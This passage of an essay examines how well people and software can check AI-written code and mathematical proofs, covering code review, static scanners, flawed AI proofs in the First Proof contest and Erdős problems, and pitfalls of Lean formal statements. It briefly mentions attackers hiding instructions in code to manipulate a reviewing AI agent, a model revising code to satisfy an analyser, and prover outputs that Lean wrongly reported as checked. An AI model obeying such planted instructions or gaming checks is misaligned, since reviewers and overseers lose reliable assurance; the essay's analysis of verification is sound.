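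Software that scans code for known kinds of mistake without running it has similar limits. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested one such security scanner, CodeQL, on 90 pieces of AI-written code that a logic solver had proved vulnerable. The scanner flagged none of them, although the AI models that had written the code identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable when asked to review them.

A scanner also becomes less informative once a system revises its code to pass it. In Kadam's experiments, a model that revised its code in response to an analyser removed more than 60% of the maintenance problems that the analyser counted. Yet an AI judge rated the result slightly below code chosen as the best of several attempts.

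### Should people stop reading code?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that organisations should stop requiring a person to approve every change. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and an earlier study at Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deeper kind. AI agents write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers approve changes because they look right and pass the tests. Monperrus considers this in one sense worse than no human review, because it creates the appearance of assurance. The paper proposes that tests, security scans and independent AI reviewers approve routine changes, while people concentrate on high-risk changes, major design decisions and code for which someone must be legally accountable.

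The article presents no new data, and Monperrus concedes that an agent that reviews code may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote it, which is a reason to use different models. Attackers can also hide instructions in code to manipulate the reviewing agent, and nobody has a complete defence against this.

Monperrus is right about how people behave. One of Dissanayake's participants described assuming that a solution was correct once it passed the tests and compulsory checks. But Monperrus goes too far in saying that human review provides no genuine assurance. Programmers in that experiment noticed nearly half of the silent defects, all of which had passed the automatic checks. Where an error would be serious, that could justify a lot of reading, provided the reviewers don't raise too many false alarms. Monperrus also relies on AI agents' high scores on SWE-bench, where tests decide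 what counts as a success, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of those successes from earlier models.

More basically, someone has to decide whether the tests cover what matters. Monperrus expects developers to spend more time specifying what software should do, and would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. But such a change may look routine. In Wu's tasks, the instructions did not mention security, and most of the code passed every functional test. A reviewing agent might check for common security flaws, but it cannot check whether code breaks a clinic's promise never to store its patients' addresses unless someone tells it about the promise.

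Reviewers have less to read when they check tests instead of code, but more than 80% of the programmers who saw the one-line assertion about close numbers failed to recognise its error. Programmers may be somewhat better at judging how much a test covers. Kaufman and Murali's participants rated how completely each assertion described its function, and for correct assertions their ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the number of faults the assertion could detect, which is too weak to rely on.

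Counting how many planted errors the tests expose is a more direct measure, but whoever plants the errors is likely to overlook the same kinds that the test writers overlooked.

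## Can reviewers spot a wrong proof by reading it?

Unless someone translates a written proof into a language that software can check, only a reader can catch a mistake in it, and that can take years. A mistake in a program, by contrast, may cause a crash or a failed test.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border never match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found the mistake.

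### Kempe's two swaps

Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Suppose someone has coloured the whole map except that country. If its neighbours use only three colours, the country can have the fourth. If they use all four, part of the map has to be recoloured to free one.

The recolouring swaps two colours at a time, say red and green. It starts from a red neighbour and includes every country that can be reached from it through an unbroken chain of red and green countries. Swapping the two colours throughout this patch never gives bordering countries the same colour, and it turns the red neighbour green. That frees red, unless a chain reaches a green neighbour, which the swap would turn red.

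The difficult case is an uncoloured country with five neighbours. Suppose they are, in order around it, red, blue, yellow, green and blue, with a red-yellow chain joining the red neighbour to the yellow one and a red-green chain joining the red neighbour to the green one. The first chain separates the first blue neighbour from the green one, so a blue-green swap can turn that blue neighbour green without changing the green one. The second chain separates the other blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a blue-yellow swap can turn that blue neighbour yellow without changing the yellow one. No neighbour is blue any more, so the country in the middle can be blue.

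Either swap is safe on its own. But the two fences can cross at a red country, and then the first swap may turn some green countries in the second fence blue, opening a gap in the fence that the second swap relied on. Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

Testing Kempe's conclusion on real maps would not have exposed the flaw in his proof, because the conclusion is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Checking whether a result looks right cannot reveal a bad proof of a true statement.

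Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem also had a flaw. According to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the audience applauded when Wiles presented the proof in Cambridge in 1993, and a reviewer found the flaw during peer review. The audience had heard a series of lectures, while the reviewer had to check the manuscript. Wiles needed another year to repair the proof.

### Where students and mathematicians look

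In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short arguments written by other students. Each was supposed to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3, but only one did. At first, 46% of the undergraduates' verdicts were right, about what random guessing would produce. The researchers then had them go back over the arguments in interviews, and by the end 81% of the verdicts were right.

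One of the bad arguments started from n = 3m and derived n² = 9m², which is a multiple of 3. The algebra is correct, but it proves that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too, which is the converse of the intended claim. A student who checks each line against the one before will find nothing wrong.

Eight students are too few to show how well undergraduates in general judge proofs. But the rise from 46% to 81% is large, so the students must have been able to see many of these errors from the start. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment also found more defects after learning how their earlier work had turned out.

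In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 mathematicians as they judged short, elementary proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time looking at the formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often, as a reader would when checking why one line follows from another. Yet the mathematicians did not always agree on which proofs were valid.

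Mathematicians check some steps and some proofs more closely than others. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Weber watched eight mathematicians judge proofs. When they doubted a step, they sometimes wrote out a proof of it, sometimes reasoned informally, and sometimes just tried a few examples. How they read also depended on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written the argument. In later interviews with Weber and Mejia-Ramos, some mathematicians said that when reading published proofs, they relied partly on other people having already read them.

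Reviewers can sensibly check some steps less closely than others when the author's reputation helps predict where the mistakes will be. A mathematician can let a respected colleague skip a routine calculation because the colleague has done hundreds like it. But an AI system that proves a hard lemma on one page may get a routine calculation wrong on the next.

### Rejecting a proof before finding the mistake

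Anyone who knows school algebra can test a supposed proof of the students' theorem by replacing 3 with 4 throughout. The theorem then becomes false, since 2² is a multiple of 4 but 2 is not. So if the argument reads just as well with 4, it must contain a mistake, even if the reader has not found it yet. The test also suggests where to look, because a correct proof has to use some fact about 3 that is not true of 4, such as its being prime, and the difficulty should appear where the proof uses that fact.

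Research mathematicians reason in the same way about harder material, and a contest in February 2026 documented them doing so. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten research questions. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not published the proofs. They tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each question's contributor commented on the best attempts.

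| Question and reviewer | What looked wrong | What the reviewer had to know |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Paul Nelson | The plan was to make a certain expression constant, which fails in the simplest case, n = 1 | In that case the integral is a Gauss sum, whose terms usually vary |
| 4, Nikhil Srivastava | The argument for an inequality about polynomials never used the fact that their roots are real | The inequality is false for polynomials in general |
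| 7, Shmuel Weinberger | The argument used only two properties of the space in question | Someone had already built a space with both properties that the argument would rule out |
| 8, Mohammed Abouzaid | The argument put each corner and each edge of a surface into a standard position, but never asked whether these choices were compatible | Fitting local pieces together is the hard part of such a problem |

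Nelson and Abouzaid both describe knowing that a proof was wrong before finding the error, the order that the algebra example suggests. Nelson knew that the plan could not work, so he looked for the first line that claimed more than is generally true. He found it in a supposedly "standard" existence result that never holds. Abouzaid wrote that it was clear in advance that there had to be a gap. Careful reading showed that it was in the third step, where the model's proof relied on choosing neighbourhoods of the edges that did not overlap those of the corners. This is impossible because an edge ends at a corner.

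In another attempt at the same question, the model adjusted the surface near the corners and then made a second adjustment along the edges. The first adjustment had changed the edges, so the second no longer applied. Kempe made much the same mistake in 1879. Abouzaid thought both attempts could be repaired with a lot of computation.

These tests are far more powerful plausibility checks than asking whether a proof reads well, but each depends on a particular piece of knowledge. Someone who has never heard of Gauss sums could still try n = 1, but would not see that anything had gone wrong.

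Skill in logic does not make up for a lack of expertise in the field. In some attempts at the first question, the model started from the claim that two ways of assigning probabilities to random fields are equivalent, and correctly deduced its answer from that claim. Both the claim and the answer are false. A careful outsider could have confirmed every inference and accepted the result, but Martin Hairer, who set the question, knew that the claim was wrong.

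Like the quick checks on a multiplication, these tests can only show that a proof is wrong. A proof can hold up in every special case the reviewer tries, use every assumption it should, and deal with the difficulty in the right place, and still be invalid because of a mistake in a calculation.

### Tao on the missing smell

Terence Tao, who won a Fields Medal in 2006, uses the word "smell" for an expert's sense that something in an argument is off. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* quotes him describing flawed AI proofs that look perfect on the surface. He says the errors are subtle, but "when you spot them, they're really stupid", and no human would have made them.

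These are the alien mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to overlook. But Tao did not measure how often mathematicians miss such errors, and some of the First Proof errors look quite human. On question 2, for example, the models found a separate solution for each case instead of one solution for all cases. Students also make the mistake of proving a weaker statement than the one they were set.

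Tao also told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, putting the emphasis in the wrong places, and that AI has broken this signal. In addition to fluent but wrong proofs, there may now be correct proofs that are badly written. After OpenAI published a large batch of AI-written proofs in October 2026, a senior mathematician tried to read one about a favourite problem. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, said he found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Rejecting it may well be the right decision for a journal, but he had not found an error.

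### First believed right, then found wrong

In the organisers' own tests of the First Proof questions, the models produced confident proofs for nearly every question, but Scientific American reports that only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. ChatGPT did respond that it could not answer the sixth. A reader who judged the proofs by their confidence would have accepted at least seven that were wrong or incomplete.

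OpenAI ran a stronger internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February, just after the organisers had released their solutions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated six days later, OpenAI says it at first believed its answer to problem 2 was probably correct. It changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It then judged that at least five of its attempts had a high chance of being correct, with several still under review.

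OpenAI employs strong mathematicians and had consulted outside experts about some of the attempts. Problem 2 is about representations of matrix groups, a specialised field, and Nelson's commentary identified the key step. The commentary discussed the organisers' own tests with ChatGPT, not OpenAI's submission, but a reader who knows where the difficulty lies can turn to that part of any attempt. The people who exposed the error therefore had a great advantage over those who first judged the answer, because someone had already solved the problem and told them what to look for. Reviewers won't have that advantage when the problem is still open.

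Google's research agent Aletheia also attempted the problems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng (2026) reports that a majority of expert assessors judged six of its ten answers correct. They were unanimous except on problem 8, where Abouzaid had found repairable gaps. Experts can evidently disagree about whether a gap is a fatal error or a detail left to the reader, as Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians did about much simpler proofs.

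### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on the 700 that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's built-in checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, marked 212 answers as potentially correct.

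Human mathematicians then went through them and could give a definite verdict on 200. Of those, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős had meant to pose.

Most of the first-round graders were not experts in the relevant fields. The team wanted them to work quickly and accepted that their judgements might be noisier. The graders cut the 212 answers to 27, which specialists then examined carefully. All 13 meaningful solutions must have been among those 27, so the first round raised their share from 6% to 48%. This is encouraging evidence that mathematicians can filter proofs outside their own field. It does not show whether people without mathematical training could do the same, or how many good answers the graders rejected.

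The other 50 technically correct answers show that checking whether each step follows is not enough to judge a proof. Aletheia often read a technical term in a legitimate sense that differed from the website's, which often made the problem trivial. In other cases, someone had copied the problem wrongly or left out a condition. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then worked out that Erdős had misstated it there.

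A plausibility check can catch mistakes here that following the steps would miss. If a problem has been on a list for decades and the solution takes three lines, a reviewer can reasonably suspect that the solver has answered an easier question. But this suspicion would be unfair to some of the good answers, because Feng and colleagues found that several of the problems were easy and had stayed open mainly because they had received little attention.

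The team's most laborious work was searching for earlier solutions and working out what each problem meant. At one stage the team counted nine new autonomous solutions, but it cut the count to five after searching the literature further and consulting outside experts.

### Three manuscripts and one minus sign

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, containing full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two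 depended on.

OpenAI announced the error itself, but either its own staff or an outside reader could have seen it first. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports that the company also revised 14 other manuscripts (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, 2026). Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others only clarified assumptions or updated a reference.

The three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts (0.4%) don't measure the error rate, because they include only manuscripts in which someone had found a fatal error by the second day, when few people can have read more than a handful. The case also shows how errors spread when papers build on one another. A reader could have checked every line of either dependent paper's argument and still accepted a false result, because the mistake was in a different document.

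The experts' tests may miss a slip such as a sign error, because the proof can still follow a sensible strategy, use its assumptions and have the difficulty in the right place. Checking a special case sometimes reveals the error, but otherwise someone has to redo the calculation.

Proof-checking software had confirmed 162 of the manuscripts, leaving 560 that people had to check by reading. At two full working days each, which would be quick for a research paper in an unfamiliar style, one mathematician would need about five years to read them all once.

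### Does a proof count if nobody has read it?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton consider the October release a form of pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify, generalise and use its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Proofs now take almost no effort to produce, but the attention needed to absorb them is as scarce as ever. DeMillo and Lipton hold that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", because nobody can learn a technique from it or find out why the theorem is true.

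One of their examples is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler had assumed that a solid had no holes or cavities without having the concepts to say so, and mathematicians needed about a hundred years of counterexamples and argument to produce a good definition. Reading a proof line by line would not have revealed this problem, because it lay in what everyone took "solid" to mean.

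DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where the audience could ask questions. The questions would soon show whether the presenter understood the result, but a talk would be a poor way to find subtle errors, as the applause for Wiles's flawed first proof suggests.

Several writers accept part of the argument. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) says that the success of proof-checking software leaves the argument's central claim standing, because trust comes from readers and an unreadable proof has no readers. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees that acceptance is social but says the three authors were wrong about where the process would lead, since mathematicians have come to use and trust proof-checking software. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*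 (2026) says that a certificate settles whether a statement is true, while the community decides whether it is "yet mathematics".

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, is less troubled by proofs that nobody fully understands. He told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and "that's fine". He added that people were very upset when a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem, but that the result is now in textbooks.

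DeMillo and Lipton are persuasive about what mathematicians want from a proof, but less so about what makes one trustworthy. Kempe's proof went through eleven years of the social process they describe before anyone found the error. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture did not need that process, because anyone who knew some calculus could confirm it in an afternoon. DeMillo and Lipton's 1979 argument still holds for long proofs in ordinary language that come with no certificate, like most of the October manuscripts. Until competent people have read such a proof, there is little reason to rely on it beyond the track record of the system that wrote it.

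Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has tried to organise that reading. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public site where people can report gaps in AI-written proofs, repair them, or certify that they seem correct. Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to open problems in group theory there without checking every detail. The plan depends on people who care about the problems checking the rest, as he hopes they will.

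### An expert who could judge

At the end of July 2026, an AI proof from OpenAI that some groups are not sofic began to circulate. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. The right reader for the proof was easy to find, and colleagues wrote to Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, to ask for his opinion.

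Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, recalls seeing that the draft's crucial step, Proposition 2.3, relied on work by Gábor Kun and on a theorem that Kun and Thom had proved in 2019. Thom could therefore say which part of the argument was new. The proposition used the theorem in "a really clever" way, but its short proof needed no new techniques. Within days Thom had explained the main ideas on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and Thom and Kun soon wrote another paper building on them.

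This is the social process that DeMillo and Lipton describe, applied quickly to a machine-written proof. It worked because the proof used methods that a living expert had helped to invent. There cannot have been many people so well placed to check it, even in this field, since most of the recent hope had rested on other approaches. The colleagues who wrote to Thom were presumably good mathematicians themselves, and they asked someone better qualified.

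Thom could tell from reading the proof whose ideas it used, but not how the model had come by them. Thom had discussed the same techniques at length with ChatGPT in the preceding months and asked OpenAI whether those conversations had contributed. An OpenAI researcher replied, "that did not happen". Thom later considered the answer misleading, because OpenAI had said in another case that it could not rule out that data derived from users had helped to improve its models.

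## Does a computer-checked proof remove the need for expertise?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian counterexample that July, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discovered with Claude. Every year people claim to have proved this conjecture, which dates from 1859, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that almost all of them are wrong. Referees had no paper to check this time, because Alpöge released the proof only as code for Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. At one line a second, reading all 17 million lines nonstop would take more than six months.

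The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Nobody can have read the whole argument by then, but nobody needed to read it all to trust the proof.

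### What the kernel checks

A Lean file contains a formal statement, which is a claim written in a language the software can read, and a proof of it. Lean turns the proof into a long series of small steps, each of which applies an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Suppose the proof uses an earlier theorem, that the square of an even number is even, to show that the square of 6 is even. The kernel accepts this step only if the file also contains a proof that 6 is even.

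Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether a reader would find it convincing. A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, like the factors of a large number, though far longer.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious ones for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. In response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A fault in the compiler that built con-leche could still let an error through, so Breitner also produced a version in another language, Rust, where the same fault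 is unlikely to occur.

Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But bugs outside the kernel have already produced false successes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in which Lean reported success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. Lean's developers have fixed that bug, and rechecking the finished proof with separate programs is a good defence against similar ones.

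### One line of Lean

The joint statement on the Riemann hypothesis lists four things that had to be true. Only the first takes knowledge of mathematics to confirm.

| What has to be true | How the communities confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
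| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two programs compared the statements |
| The proof is valid | Several independent checkers accepted it |

A reviewer can compile a proof without knowing any number theory, but may need a very large computer to do it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

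*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement of the hypothesis, which fits on one line. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

To judge this line, a reader has to know that the zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, that the hypothesis excludes those points, and that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) starts at −2. If the line said −2(n + 2), the excluded points would start at −4, and −2 would be a counterexample. The line mentions 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, whereas Lean gives every function a value everywhere. The reader also has to know that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is correct.

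*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude can't have chosen a convenient version. Lean users had discussed the same precaution for other open problems (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). They suggested writing the statement of each problem in a separate "challenge file", but warned that the file could itself contain a mistake.

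Sutherland's log of the checks shows that little of the code affects what the theorem says. The whole proof contains 1,468,418 declarations, mostly definitions and theorems. The file that states the main theorem and four related ones needs 51,692 of them (3.5%), all from Mathlib. Someone who trusts Mathlib needs to read only the one line for the Riemann hypothesis. Con-leche checked everything else in just over three minutes.

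Someone who doesn't know the software can misread even the log. Two checkers were older versions that couldn't process one kind of definition in the proof, and the log lists them as having "declined" it, which sounds like a rejection. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

Specialists now look to Lean even when a proof uses their own ideas. In December 2026 OpenAI released two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, which means that some four-dimensional space is topologically the same as the sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it. One proof uses tools that Kim Morrison helped invent, but only the other had a Lean version. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that the proof without one might therefore be "nonsense", and began translating it into Lean the same day.

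### When 2 − 3 is 0

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b is therefore false in Lean, because 2 − 3 + 3 is 3.

| a | b | a − b in Lean | a − b + b | Equal to a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
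| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |

The statement is false whenever b is larger than a, though it looks obviously true. It would be true if the file declared a and b as integers, using the symbol ℤ instead of ℕ. Lean has other conventions like this, such as 2/0 = 0, and a mathematician who has never used Lean could easily miss them all.

This particular mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. The same is true of an example in the Xena post, which looks like Fermat's last theorem but does not exclude zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

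Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. One example is the claim that a − b is even whenever a is smaller than b. This is false in ordinary arithmetic, since 2 − 3 is −1. But when a and b are natural numbers in Lean, a − b is 0 whenever a is smaller than b. Since 0 is even, the kernel will accept a proof. A reader who assumes the minus sign means ordinary subtraction will think that a computer has confirmed something false.

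An impossible hypothesis makes any conclusion provable. Suppose a theorem's assumptions imply both P and not-P. P implies "P or Q", whatever Q is. Since P is also false, Q must be true. Lean would therefore accept the theorem "if n is a natural number smaller than 0, then every even number is a perfect square".

Other contradictions can be harder to see. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem about repeating sequences in which N was supposed to be the smallest period, the shortest distance the sequence can shift and still match itself. The Lean version required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is one of those numbers, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it. The condition could not be met, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

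A reviewer can guard against contradictory assumptions without following the proof, by asking the author for one example that satisfies all of them. If Lean confirms the example, the assumptions are consistent, but the theorem may still be weaker than the author intended.

### How often do experts get the statement wrong?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such defects in five widely used collections of Lean problems for testing AI provers. Their software searched about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of these collections and reported 4,833 possible defects. In 398 cases it also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions were impossible to satisfy. Many of the others are warnings, for example that a subtraction might go below zero. The versions overlap, so neither figure gives an error rate.

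They also found statements that dropped a condition, translated only half of a problem or used the wrong kind of number. When they corrected some of the statements, the scores of AI provers rose in some cases and fell in others.

Sometimes the original problem was wrong before anyone translated it into Lean. In one problem, the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy were supposed to satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the first equation 28 and the right side 40. Someone had swapped x and u. With the swap corrected, x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides are 16. Anyone with school algebra could have found this error by trying one case. The Lean version had a second error, because it omitted the definition u = y − 2x.

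The auditors' own examples show that judging a formal statement takes mathematical knowledge as well as knowledge of Lean. One textbook exercise concerns linear maps on a space with finitely many dimensions, and its Lean version leaves out "finitely many". Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrongly say that the result needs this condition. The result holds whenever the map's null space has a complement, a second subspace that meets it only at zero and combines with it to give the whole space. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees that every subspace has a complement. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise but still true.

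Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about careful experts in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months, they translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal into Lean by hand. They reviewed each translation in depth, consulting the papers' authors when the meaning was unclear. Then they had AI models look for mistakes and checked the findings themselves.

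The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Nobody has reported further mistakes since the collection came out. By October 2026, people had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the statements, so at least those 40 are not false.

The team chose mostly theorems whose concepts Mathlib already defined, so errors may be more common in harder material. AI systems that translate theorems on their own do much worse. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on research-level mathematics in which 61.8% of the best agent's statements compiled but only 11.2% had the right meaning.

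### How much is left to read

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had all the definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, was harder. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems. Buzzard counts around 5,600 of these lines, about 2%, as crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that are complicated to describe. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

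Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its theorem is stated correctly. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. A successful proof therefore makes that kind of mistake very unlikely. It doesn't rule out a list with groups that don't belong, because extra groups make the theorem easier to prove.

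For some problems, writing the formal statement is itself a large project. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean, without proving it, took more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib.

### When the paper and the code differ

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". The certification took OpenAI 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that translating the 166-page paper into Lean by hand would take 132,800 hours, on the rough assumption that a research page takes 20 times as long as a textbook page.

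A 2026 preprint found mismatches between a paper and its Lean files, though it treats this as a separate question from whether the theorem is true. Jana and colleagues explain that Lean can confirm that a formal proof obeys the rules and has no gaps, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, and whether the formal proof follows the paper's argument.

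If the paper and the Lean files differ only in their arguments, the theorem is just as secure, but the computer check doesn't cover the written proof. A mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper would have to find it in the Lean files or check it by reading. If the statements differ, the files may not support the paper's main claim.

By mid-November, 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily have thought it did.

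### Two sets of Lean files about one conjecture

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. From any group, mathematicians can build an algebra of operators called its group von Neumann algebra. According to MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group for infinite groups that meet two technical conditions, called ICC and property (T).

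Adding two-digit binary numbers shows how an algebra can fail to determine its group. With carrying, and ignoring any third digit, 01 + 01 = 10, and adding four 01s gives 00. Without carrying, 01 + 01 = 00, and adding any number to itself gives 00. These are different groups of four elements, but the algebra of each is four copies of the complex numbers, so the algebra doesn't show whether the addition used carrying. Finite groups are not ICC, so this example does not refute the conjecture. OpenAI's construction puts a similar difference inside infinite groups that are supposed to meet both conditions.

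In September theHigherGeometer shared the abstract of a preprint in which Nielsen calls OpenAI's disproof "invalid" and concludes that the conjecture remains open. Nielsen reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code, finding "two independent paths to failure", and confirming both in Lean with "zero errors and zero sorry" (Lean uses *sorry* to mark a missing proof).

An outsider with a large enough computer could compile both sets of files but would learn little from a clean result. A file that proves only that 1 + 1 = 2 also compiles with zero errors and zero `sorry`. If both sets pass and use only Lean's standard axioms, their theorems can't contradict each other unless the axioms are inconsistent or the checkers have a bug. So at least one side's formal theorem would have to differ in meaning from its author's English description.

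Someone who knows Lean but not operator algebras could also put both theorems in one file. If Nielsen had proved the opposite of OpenAI's theorem about the same groups, this person could derive a contradiction in a few lines, which would show that Lean was broken. If the theorems were compatible, the person still wouldn't know whose definitions were wrong.

Specialists have answered Nielsen only indirectly. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different counterexample. Zhou found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft of the proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions, and thanks Cyril Houdayer, who had proposed a narrower version of the conjecture, and Yehuda Shalom, whose theorem about property (T) the paper uses. The paper dates from August, so it does not reply to the abstract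 that circulated in September. But the conjecture would remain open only if both Zhou's counterexample and OpenAI's failed. MathWorld lists the conjecture as disproved.

These are good reasons to doubt Nielsen's conclusion, and an outsider can understand them, but they are mostly reasons to trust one group of people over another. To settle the dispute from the files, someone would have to compare each side's definitions of ICC, property (T) and the algebra with the standard ones, which is much less work than following 37,000 lines of proof. An outsider could probably find the relevant lines by searching for the names, but would need someone who knows property (T) to check that those lines actually define it.

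## Can reviewers recognise a false scientific claim?

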